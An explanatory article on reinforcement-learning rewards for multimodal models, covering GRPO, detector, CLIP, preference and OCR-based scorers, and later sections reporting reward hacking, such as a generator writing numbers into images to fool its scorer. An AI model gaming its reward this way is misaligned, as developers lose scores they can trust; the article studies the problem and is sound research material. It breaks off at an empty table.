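# Tool-Based Rewards and Self-Evaluation in Training Multimodal Models

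## What is a reward signal for a multimodal model, and who can supply it?

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often text and images. Developers first train it on large collections of existing images and text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scorer assigns each output a number called the reward signal, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In this stage, researchers call the model that produces the outputs the "policy".

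A program can use the rules of chess to determine who won and assign the reward, but no such rules determine whether a picture matches its description. Somebody has to build or choose a scorer, and training will push the policy towards whatever raises the score.

How hard it is to supply a reward signal depends on the kind of model. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A typical task is a geometry diagram with the question "how large is angle ABC?". In the usual training set-up, as *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes it, each item consists of an image, a question and a known answer. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares that answer with the known one. The reward is binary, right or wrong.

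An image generator takes text and returns a picture. Many of the experiments in this field start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open-weight image generator. A typical prompt is "a photo of four giraffes", which follows a template from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark that tests whether generators get objects, counts, colours and positions right. Many pictures would satisfy this prompt, so there is no stored answer to compare the output with.

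A unified model can both understand and generate images. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes one design, used in the model BAGEL, in which one part of the network handles understanding, another handles generation, and the two exchange information at every layer. Such a model could draw a red mug to the left of a laptop and then answer a question about where the mug is. This means it can also grade its own drawing, which a model that only generates images cannot do.

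### From scores to training

Much of the recent work on all three kinds of model uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed it as an alternative that needs less computation than an older method, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to estimate how well the policy will do. GRPO instead draws several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average score as the estimate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, reports drawing 16 outputs per question.

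Each output then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which brought GRPO to the current type of image generator, scores counting prompts as 1 − |objects found − objects requested| ÷ objects requested. If the giraffe prompt asks for four giraffes and a group of four images shows four, two, six and none, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, so the standard deviation is about 0.354. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

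These values use the population formula for the standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three gives 1.22 instead of 1.41. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the group's rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

Training now raises the probability of the four-giraffe image and lowers that of the empty one. The images with two and six giraffes have no direct effect on the update, although both are wrong. To keep one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO divides each output's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that produced it, and limits how much this ratio can influence the update.

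Dividing by the standard deviation means that only relative differences within the group count. Rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so a trivial or accidental difference in score can push the policy as hard as a real one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out a related bias toward questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the small standard deviation makes their advantages larger. With 16 outputs and a right-or-wrong reward, a single pass among fifteen failures has an advantage of about 3.87, compared with 1 for each pass in a group that splits evenly. If the single pass is a scoring error, the policy is pushed toward that error more strongly than toward a correct pass in the even group. If all 16 outputs receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the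 policy learns nothing from the group.

Image generators need an adjustment before they can be trained with GRPO, which requires a probability for each step and variety within each group. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, and the starting noise determines the whole path. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step, with a correction term that preserves the original model's distribution of images. Every step then gets the finished picture's advantage. Chen and colleagues instead use a model that first writes an image as 729 discrete tokens, much as a language model writes words, and a separate network then turns the tokens into pixels. They freeze that network and apply GRPO only to the tokens.

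Most versions of GRPO also contain a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The algorithm computes the divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. It then multiplies the divergence by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the objective. For the generators that Liu and colleagues train, the divergence is a weighted squared difference between the directions in which the two models would move the picture at each step. A larger coefficient keeps the policy closer to the reference but slows its progress on the reward. The reference can also change during training. DeepSeek's engineers used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the model move far from its starting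 point in stages.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The counting rule doesn't cover anatomy, lighting or background. A picture of four giraffes with fused legs earns the full reward of 1 if the counting program finds four. The rule is a proxy reward, a score used in training in place of the quality it is meant to measure.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalises the distinction by writing r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy. It calls r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Early in training, r* and r̃ tend to rise together. As optimisation continues, the policy moves towards unusual outputs on which nobody has tested the scorer, and there the proxy can diverge from the objective. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

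Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the intended quality, or while lowering it. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, under which optimising the proxy must reduce expected performance on the true objective. Only the broader definition covers a policy whose score rises while the quality of its images stays the same. Neither definition implies intention on the model's part, because the algorithm reinforces any output that scores above the group's mean, whatever the reason for the score.

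An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that image quality can fall even as the reward rises, and that a KL penalty can limit the loss. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards from the GenEval checks, once with the penalty and once without. Both runs raised the share of correct images from 63% to 95%. They then used DeQA, a model that rates image quality, to score images generated from a separate set of varied prompts. The original generator scored 4.07, compared with 4.01 after training with the penalty and 2.77 after training without it.

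DeQA is also a learned proxy, but scores on three other automatic measures fell too, and the sample images in Liu and colleagues' paper are visibly degraded. Training failed differently when they used PickScore, a model trained on human choices between pairs of images, as the reward. Without the penalty, the quality scores held up, possibly because PickScore overlaps with the measures used to check it, but the images became less varied. They converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results.

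The KL penalty helps by keeping the model near its starting point, which already drew decent and varied pictures. This preserves some of what the reward leaves out, even though the penalty itself doesn't measure image quality or variety. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which proposes a different way of limiting updates to image generators, also credits the penalty with reducing reward hacking and the forgetting of abilities from earlier training. With the penalty, Liu and colleagues needed longer training to reach the same reward, and they still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

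### Four sources of a score

People could in principle supply the rewards directly, but in most cases there are too many outputs to judge. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, generated 8,192 outputs in each round of sampling. Human judgements therefore usually enter training indirectly, through models trained to predict them. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods for language models, divides automated feedback into self-rewarding, trained models, predefined rules, knowledge bases and tools. For multimodal models, it is convenient to distinguish four sources, which differ in how independent the scorer is of the policy and how much of the scorer is learned from data.

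| Source of the score | What happens | Independence from the policy | How much is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Fixed code compares an answer with a stored one, or measures the output directly | Complete | Nothing |
| External tool | A fixed rule converts the output of a detector, image-text encoder or text reader into a number | High, as a rule | The perception, but not the rule |
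| External judge | A separate language or vision-language model examines the output and gives a verdict | Depends on where the judge came from | Nearly everything |
| The policy itself | The model, or a copy of it, scores its own output | Little or none | Everything |

Some scorers share features of two rows. PickScore is like a tool because it is a fixed model that returns a number, but it is also like a judge because the number rates the picture overall without an explicit rule.

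Independence matters because a scorer that shares the policy's weaknesses will miss the policy's errors. If a unified model has a poor grasp of "to the left of", it may draw the mug on the wrong side and then approve the drawing. A stronger worry is that models might favour outputs simply because they are their own, which experiments would need to test. Using a separate judge does not automatically remove the problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that was a separate component but was trained from earlier checkpoints of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was meant to score.

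The learned share also matters because a learned scorer generalises from examples and can be badly wrong on outputs unlike them. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. It could not avoid learned rewards when teaching the model to be generally helpful, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. This is a developer's report of its own experience, without a controlled comparison in the main account, but the company acted on it in an expensive training run.

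Learned scorers, however, can be applied to more qualities than fixed code, which can compare two numbers but cannot judge whether a picture of a wedding looks joyful. A vision-language model can at least attempt that judgement. The policy can evaluate its own outputs over a similar range without a second model. This evaluation need not be written. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026), for example, trains an image generator with GRPO on a signal derived from the generator's own confidence.

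### Two uses of the word "verifiable"

Papers in this field often describe their rewards as verifiable, which suggests that they belong in the top row of the table. The term came from work on text. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an open language model, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that replaces the learned reward model with a function. The function checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, likewise defines verifiable rewards as deterministic signals that a program can check.

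The definition also applies to vision-language models, as long as the question has a known answer. Their input includes an image, but their output is text, and comparing "40" with "40" is exact and requires no perception. The check is still a proxy. Wang and colleagues observe that a reward for the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a model that guesses correctly without using the image scores as well as one that reads the diagram.

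Papers disagree about which rewards for generated images count as "verifiable". Chen and colleagues apply the term to GenEval's object checks and to the scoring of rendered text by a text reader, and they call PickScore, CLIPScore and similar measures "model-based". Liu and colleagues use "verifiable" in the same way. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, reserve it for Python functions that work on the pixels without any learned detector, text reader, encoder or vision-language model. They class object detectors, which GenEval uses, among the unreliable reward models that their method is meant to replace.

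Both sides have a point, because GenEval applies an exact rule to the output of neural networks. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, the number of detected giraffes must be four. Ghosh and colleagues detect objects with Mask2Former, a neural network trained on photographs of everyday objects, which outlines each object and gives it a confidence value. They normally accept detections with confidence above 0.3, but they raise the threshold to 0.9 for counting because the network otherwise reports too many objects when several of the same type appear together. For colours, they use a second network, the image-text encoder CLIP, to pick the best match from a list of colour names. Using CLIP makes the division between verifiable and model-based rewards harder to defend, since CLIPScore, which is classed as model-based, relies on an encoder of the same family.

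Ghosh and colleagues found that the detector can merge overlapping objects of one type into a single detection and makes errors on clip art, and that holes in an object can cause errors in the colour check. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the picture shows five standing close together, the detector may count four, and the exact rule then gives the wrong picture a full reward.

To check GenEval against human judgment, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 images. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. This is a good result for an automatic test, but it is weaker evidence about a training reward, because two thirds of the images came from 2023 generators and the rest from a collection of existing pictures.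 None came from a policy trained for thousands of updates to score highly on GenEval's detector.

Later work suggests that the match has worsened as generators have changed. Li and colleagues report that GenEval2, a successor benchmark, replaced the detector with a vision-language judge because the detector's scores had diverged from human judgements on stronger generators. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generators at the time of use, had the language model GPT-5.5 re-examine images that the original GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged some of them correct, disagreeing with GenEval over colours, counts and positions. However, this audit relied on another learned model. It also covered only rejected images, so it could not detect incorrect images that GenEval had passed, which are the errors that reward hacking exploits.

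A deterministic check uses only fixed code to turn an output into a score. A tool-based reward applies a fixed rule to what an external program or model reports, and with a learned tool the score can be no more reliable than that report. This distinction affects what one can infer from results on text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but its examples are mathematical answers in a box and programs run against test cases, so the claim does not extend to a detector-based reward just because that reward is also called rule-based.

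## How is a reward built from detectors, image-text encoders and text readers?

An object detector returns labelled boxes, an image-text encoder returns vectors, and a text reader returns a string. To turn these outputs into a reward, the designer has to express the prompt in a form that a program can compare with them, then decide how many points to deduct for each mismatch. These decisions affect the reward as much as the tool's accuracy does.

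### Object detectors

Ghosh and colleagues generate GenEval's prompts from templates, so the scoring program works from a short list of requirements and doesn't have to parse sentences. The six templates are for a single object, two different objects, several objects of one type, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position relative to each other, and two objects in two different colours. A script fills the gaps with object names, the numbers two to four, eleven basic colours, and the relations "above", "below", "to the left of" and "to the right of".

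For each object it finds, the detector outputs a label, a confidence value, a box and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The program discards detections below a confidence threshold, then checks that every requested type of object is present and, for counting prompts, that the number of objects matches the prompt exactly.

To check an object's colour, the program first crops the image to the object's box and uses the mask to replace the background with plain grey. CLIP then compares the result with "a photo of a red apple", "a photo of a green apple" and so on through the eleven colours, and the check passes only if the best match is the requested colour. Ghosh and colleagues found that cropping and masking greatly improved this step.

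To check positions, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. An apple counts as left of a cup only if its centre is further left by a minimum distance that grows with the size of the boxes. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because generators often draw objects that overlap.

An image scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. This suits a benchmark, but in training it gives an image with one mistake the same score as an empty one. Liu and colleagues therefore give partial credit. Their counting rule, used in the giraffe example above, subtracts points in proportion to the error. The published formula has no lower limit, so an image with six giraffes scores −1 if the prompt asked for two, while an empty image scores 0. On colour and position prompts, an image gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

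Liu and colleagues also used more training prompts of the kinds the original generator handled badly. It got 24% of position prompts right and 98% of single-object prompts. Of every 17 training prompts, seven concerned position, five counting, three a pair of coloured objects, one a single colour and one two objects. None asked for just a single object.

GenEval's detector knows 80 types of object, taken from a collection of labelled photographs called MS COCO. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, instead used Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts object names as text, to train the unified model Janus-Pro. Before training, the language model GPT-4o mini extracts the objects and their attributes from each prompt, which does the job of GenEval's templates. The rule then depends on what the prompt contains:

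| Prompt contains | Detector reward |
|---|---|
| A spatial relation | 0.6 × spatial score + 0.4 × share of requested objects found |
| A number | Share of object types found in exactly the requested number |
| Neither | Share of requested objects found |

The spatial score is 1 if the objects are in the right direction from each other and further apart than a threshold, and 0 if the direction is wrong. If the direction is right but the objects are too close, the score is the "intersection over union" of their bounding boxes, which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. This is an odd choice, because when the objects are too close, the score rises as they overlap more.

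### One picture, three scores

For example, a generator might be given the prompt "three red apples to the left of a blue cup" and draw exactly that, with one apple partly hidden behind another. The detector output below is invented and gives positions in pixels from the left edge of the image.

| Label | Confidence | Box, left to right | Centre | Colour chosen by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.97 | 40–140 | 90 | Red |
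| Apple | 0.94 | 170–270 | 220 | Red |
| Apple | 0.62 | 120–190 | 155 | Red |
| Cup | 0.98 | 340–460 | 400 | Blue |

GenEval has no template that combines a number, colours and a position, but a program can run GenEval's checks one after another. The program discards the hidden apple because it falls below the 0.9 threshold for counting. It still finds apples and a cup, all in the right colours. The two remaining apples lie 310 and 180 pixels to the left of the cup. If the margin is a tenth of the combined widths of an apple's box and the cup's box, it comes to 22 pixels, so the position is right too. But the program counts two apples instead of three, and because the score is all-or-nothing, the correct picture gets 0.

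A simple partial-credit score is the average of the four checks, with Liu and colleagues' formula for the count:

(1 for presence + 2/3 for count + 1 for colour + 1 for position) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.917

Jiang and colleagues' rule gives a third result. The prompt contains both a relation and a number, but the formula's case for relations comes first and doesn't include a count. Both types of object are present and the direction is right, so the reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. A picture of a single green apple to the left of a yellow cup would also score 1.

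The difference affects training once GRPO compares this picture with others. Suppose the group has three others: one that the detector reads perfectly, one with six red apples to the right of a blue cup, and one of an empty table. Under all-or-nothing scoring, only the perfectly read picture gets 1, and the picture with the missed apple has an advantage of −0.58, the same as the empty table. Under partial credit, the perfectly read picture scores 1, the one with the missed apple 0.917, the one with six apples 0.5, and the empty table 0. The picture with the missed apple then has an advantage of +0.79.

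Partial credit does not help if the other three pictures are all perfect. The picture with the missed apple gets an advantage of −1.73 with or without it, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap.

### What a detector reward leaves out

A detector reward checks whether an object is recognisable, which is a much weaker condition than being well drawn. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* with 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair shared a prompt, but people had judged one to be free of visible flaws and the other to be flawed. Typical flaws in generated images include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merge into each other. The reward based on Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. It scored the clean image higher in 46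 pairs and the flawed one higher in 13.

The set is small, and Hong and colleagues assembled it to contain flaws, so we can't use it to estimate how often a generator produces them. It does show that the reward is mostly insensitive to local shape, which a policy could exploit. The reward doesn't measure physical plausibility either, for the same reason, so an image of three apples floating in mid-air to the left of a cup passes every check.

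Objects outside the detector's vocabulary are a problem mainly for GenEval. A detector with 80 labels cannot confirm that an image contains a teapot if "teapot" is not one of them, so the training prompts cannot include teapots. The policy can still improve on objects it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on 60 of the object types and tested it on the other 20, where its accuracy rose from 64% to 90%.

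That test used the same detector. T2I-CompBench++ is a stronger test, with objects and relations that differ substantially from GenEval's. On this benchmark, the generator trained on GenEval-style prompts improved from 0.285 to 0.545 on spatial relations in the image plane and from 0.593 to 0.675 on numbers. Its score for texture, which the reward does not cover, fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

Neither rule handles negation. GenEval's templates contain no "without" or "no", and Jiang and colleagues' rule gives points for each object on the extracted list that appears in the picture. If the language model lists "cup" for the prompt "a table with no cup", a picture with a cup scores higher than one without.

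Word order is less likely to cause errors, because the template or the extraction step has already determined which object belongs on the left. The scoring program compares positions with this stored requirement, so any confusion between "an apple left of a cup" and "a cup left of an apple" would have to come from the extraction step.

### Image-text encoders

An encoder such as CLIP removes the need for a list of requirements. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector *u* and one that turns a text into a vector *v* of the same length. CLIP learned from a large collection of images with captions, through training that pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

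cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction give 1, and vectors at right angles give 0. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, and no single entry stands for "apple" or "three".

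CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how well an image matches a text, relies on this similarity. It accepts any prompt but compresses everything in it into one number. Ghosh and colleagues compared CLIPScore with GenEval on their human annotations, which marked images as right or wrong. To convert CLIPScore's similarities into the same two categories, they used the best cut-off for each of the six tasks. They also replaced the original CLIP with the version that agreed best with the annotators.

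Even with these advantages, CLIPScore matched the annotators 80% of the time, compared with 83% for GenEval. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours, but 22 percentage points worse on counting and clearly worse on position.

The result for position is related to word order. "A dog above a chair" and "a chair above a dog" contain the same words, so an encoder can tell the right picture from the wrong one only if word order changes the text vector in a useful way. CLIP's training does not strongly require this. The objects alone are usually enough to match a picture of a dog and a chair with its caption, because the other captions mention neither.

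Negation causes a similar problem. "A street without cars" shares most of its words with captions of streets full of cars, and the cosine calculation has no step that could reverse a word's effect. The encoder would have to learn the reversal from captions, which mostly describe what is in a picture. GenEval's prompts contain no negation, so Ghosh and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure how large this problem is.

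### Encoders trained on human choices

CLIPScore measures only how well an image matches its text, and a dull or ugly image can match its prompt perfectly. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) also measure image quality. According to Hong and colleagues, PickScore and HPSv2, the second version of HPS, are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human preference data.

Training on choices between two images usually works by turning a difference in scores into a probability. The encoder scores image A and image B against the prompt, typically with the cosine multiplied by a scale factor. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then

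P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 22.5 and B scores 21.5, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 73%. If the person chose B, training adjusts the encoder to narrow or reverse the gap. A ranking of several images provides several such pairs. After training on many choices, the direction of the vectors reflects what people liked as well as what the picture shows.

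When Liu and colleagues trained their generator on PickScore with a KL penalty, its average score on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31. They set the penalty's coefficient to 0.01 for this reward and 0.04 for object and text rewards.

A preference score does not reveal which quality earned the points. Jiang and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with one reward at a time and measured the results on T2I-CompBench, the predecessor of the benchmark above, so their figures give some idea of what each reward registers:

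| Reward used in training | Colour | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Janus-Pro) | 0.636 | 0.206 |
| Human preference model | 0.813 | 0.238 |
| Object detector | 0.742 | 0.304 |

The preference model improved colour much more than the detector did, and the detector improved positions more. Jiang and colleagues attribute the preference model's small gain on positions to its poor handling of relations between objects. The detector reward improved colour even though it does not check it. They attribute this gain to more of the requested objects appearing in the pictures, since a missing object cannot have the right colour.

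HPS is trained on human choices, but it often fails to penalise deformed objects, which people dislike. On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, it scored the clean image higher in 108 and the flawed one higher in 94, little better than chance. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", it gave the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299. ImageReward, a preference model built on a different encoder, BLIP, did better, with 133 correct, 7 ties and 62 wrong. A preference score covers the whole picture, so attractive colours or lighting can outweigh a local fault.

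### Text readers

For rendered text, the tool is an optical character recognition program, which converts the letters in an image into a string. Liu and colleagues trained on prompts of the form: a sign that says, followed by the required words in quotation marks. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 such prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing. The reward is

r = max(1 − N_e ÷ N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the number of characters inside the quotation marks. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the text in the picture into the requested text. The maximum keeps long strings of gibberish from scoring below zero.

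If the sign should say "FRESH BREAD", N_ref is 11, counting the space. "FRESH BRED" lacks one character and scores 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91. "BREAD FRESH" has all the right letters but needs six substitutions, so it scores about 0.45. Unlike an image-text encoder, this reward is sensitive to word order by construction.

However, the score does not account for meaning. If a sign should read "DO NOT ENTER" but reads "DO ENTER", it is missing four of twelve characters and scores 0.67, the same as if any other four characters were missing.

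Chen and colleagues used the same prompts with the text reader PaddleOCR. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%, but they measured accuracy with the reward itself, on new prompts. The reward formula includes only characters, so it does not check whether there is a sign, whether the letters sit naturally on it, or whether they look good. A reader that tolerates distorted print may accept malformed letters, and one that was not trained on a script or decorative typeface cannot score it reliably.

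### Scoring a written answer with tools

Tools can also score the text that a vision-language model writes. If the correct answer is known, fixed code can compare it with the model's answer, but this does not check the reasoning and requires a known answer for every training question. In *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use tools to score the reasoning without needing a known answer for every question. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions about images, using a five-term reward.

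| Term | Tool | Calculation | Benchmark average without this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Sentence-BERT, a text encoder | Mean cosine similarity between each sentence of the reasoning and the final answer | 80.5 |
| Lexical fidelity | ROUGE-L, a fixed formula | Overlap between reasoning and answer, based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order | 80.9 |
| Non-redundancy | Fixed code | 1 − repeated word pairs ÷ all word pairs | 80.2 |
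| Visual grounding | The detector DETR, CLIP and a program that finds mentions of things in text | For each mention, the highest cosine similarity with any detected region; then the mean over all mentions | 78.5 |
| Step coherence | DeBERTa, a textual-entailment model | Mean over neighbouring steps of min(e, 1 − c) | 78.1 |

A textual-entailment model takes two statements and estimates whether the second follows from the first. In the last row, *e* is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, and *c* is the probability that it contradicts it. The right-hand column gives the seven-billion-parameter version's average score over six benchmarks. That model scored 74.8 before training and 81.4 after training with all five terms. The visual and coherence terms contribute most, and the model reached 80.7 with only those two. The differences between the other three terms are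 small, and the table includes no repeated runs.

To put the terms on one scale, Zhang and colleagues cut off each raw score at its 1st and 99th percentiles and stretch the rest to run from 0 to 1. The combined reward is a weighted sum:

R = λ_sem · s_sem + λ_lex · s_lex + λ_nr · s_nr + λ_vis · s_vis + λ_step · s_step

The weights are not fixed numbers. Each depends on an estimate of how reliable its term is:

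λ_k = exp(α · reliability of term k) ÷ sum of exp(α · reliability) over all five terms

The weights add up to 1, and a larger α concentrates them on the most reliable terms. The paper suggests estimating a term's reliability from its correlation with correct answers on a small labelled set, the inverse of its variance, or its stability during training. It also gives the option of weighting each term equally, at 1/5. Inverse variance needs no labels, but it favours terms that hardly vary, and GRPO can learn only from differences in reward.

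With equal weights and invented scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.69. Zhang and colleagues then multiply it by a "cooling" factor, which depends on ℓ, the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. A low ℓ means that the policy gave its own words a high probability. The main text defines the adjusted reward as

R_adj = R^γ · σ(κ(ℓ − c₀))

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the suggested settings are γ = 1, κ = 5 and c₀ = 0.1. If ℓ is 0.5, the factor is 0.88 and the reward falls to 0.61. The appendix reverses the sign and uses κ(c₀ − ℓ), which makes the factor 0.12 and the reward 0.08. The first version suppresses answers the policy is very confident about, while the second suppresses uncertain ones. The paper's theoretical argument that cooling protects against reward hacking relies on the second version.

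The five terms come from outside the policy, despite the word "self-rewarded" in the title. Two are deterministic checks on the text, and the other three come from pretrained networks that stay frozen during training. Only the cooling factor uses the policy's own probabilities. The appendix says that the method relies on external tools, and contrasts them with a score that the policy gives itself.

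None of the five terms compares the answer with the correct one. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can therefore score well, as long as it is consistent and mentions things in the picture. The first two terms also depend on the form of the answer. If the answer is only an option letter, as one of the paper's benchmark prompts requires, the similarity between the reasoning and that letter means very little.

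The visual term can match a mention only to a region that DETR has marked. It takes the best match for each mention separately, so "the cup is left of the apples" and "the apples are left of the cup" get the same score if the program extracts "cup" and "apples" from both. A correct statement that there is no cat in the picture can also lower the reward, because the program may extract "cat" and no region will match it well. Zhang and colleagues suggest spaCy's named-entity recogniser for the extraction, but standard models of this kind detect names of people, places and organisations, and would miss a common noun such as "cup".

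The entailment term does respond to negation and word order, because it compares whole statements, but it does not use the image. Entailment models normally divide their probability among "follows", "contradicts" and "neither", which add up to 1, so *e* can never be larger than 1 − *c*. The minimum is then always *e*, and the term penalizes a contradiction no more than a change of subject. It also gives a low score to a step that adds a new observation from the image, because the step does not follow from the previous one, and a high score to a step that rewords the previous one.

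## How do models exploit tool-based rewards?

Some of the first experiments that trained image generators with reinforcement learning produced reward hacking. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a method for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, a vision-language model examined the finished picture and provided the reward. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and the vision-language model rewarded this even when the number of animals was wrong.

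Other early exploits affected image style. Hong and colleagues write that DRaFT, a 2023 method that passes a reward model's gradient back into the generator, sometimes made images less varied and gave them visual patterns typical of the reward model in use. The gradient shows which small pixel changes would raise the score, so some researchers suspected that such methods are especially prone to reward hacking. GRPO uses only the score, not its gradient, but reward hacking still occurred in Liu and colleagues' GenEval runs.

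Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, recorded how such a failure develops. They trained an image generator using the gradient of a single reward, CLIP similarity, and tracked three other learned scores. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well the image matches the prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference.

| Score | Human choices it predicts correctly | Change after 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
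|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, the reward rose while the preference scores hardly moved. In the last 100 steps, the reward rose only another 0.7 percentage points, while HP fell by 3.4. From the reward curve alone, the run would have seemed to be levelling off.

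Ba and colleagues attribute this exploitation partly to weak scorers. CLIP agrees with people's choices between two pictures 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also blame the training objective, which sets a constant C as the highest reachable reward and minimises C minus the weighted sum of the rewards, although the highest reachable score differs from prompt to prompt. C itself does no harm because a constant doesn't affect the gradient. But this loss keeps pushing the generator towards higher scores even after it reaches the best score that a good picture for the prompt can earn. GRPO compares only pictures made for the same prompt, which removes the differences between prompts but not the push for a higher score.

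### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different rewards on the same model. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, the one-billion-parameter version of the unified model in Jiang and colleagues' study, for about 3,000 steps on that study's prompts. One run used HPS as the reward, another used the Grounding DINO detector, and a third combined the two. A fourth used ORM, a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. During each run they tracked eight scores, most of which were not part of the reward.

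| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Scores for objects and for matching the prompt | Vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Its own | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes built around the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM | Its own | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
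| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern | Still saturated and unrealistic |

The Aesthetic Score comes from a small network that uses CLIP's image vector to predict how attractive people will find a picture. Hong and colleagues also tracked PickScore, a judge model called UnifiedReward, and VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. None of these three rose consistently in any run. In the HPS run, scores started to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

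The changes in style follow from what each scorer measures. Stronger colours raise HPS and are easier to produce than a better-drawn hand. A large object on a plain background is easy to detect. If the prompt contains no number, Jiang and colleagues' detector rule deducts nothing for extra copies. For the prompt "a photo of a cow", the runs with Grounding DINO and ORM often produced duplicated or distorted animals.

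Deformed objects appeared under all four rewards. In one example, a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two rewards didn't help, because neither reliably penalises this kind of fault.

The test on 202 image pairs described above measures how well the scorers detect such flaws. Hong and colleagues calculated each scorer's accuracy by giving it 1 point when it rated the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing when it rated the flawed image higher.

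| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
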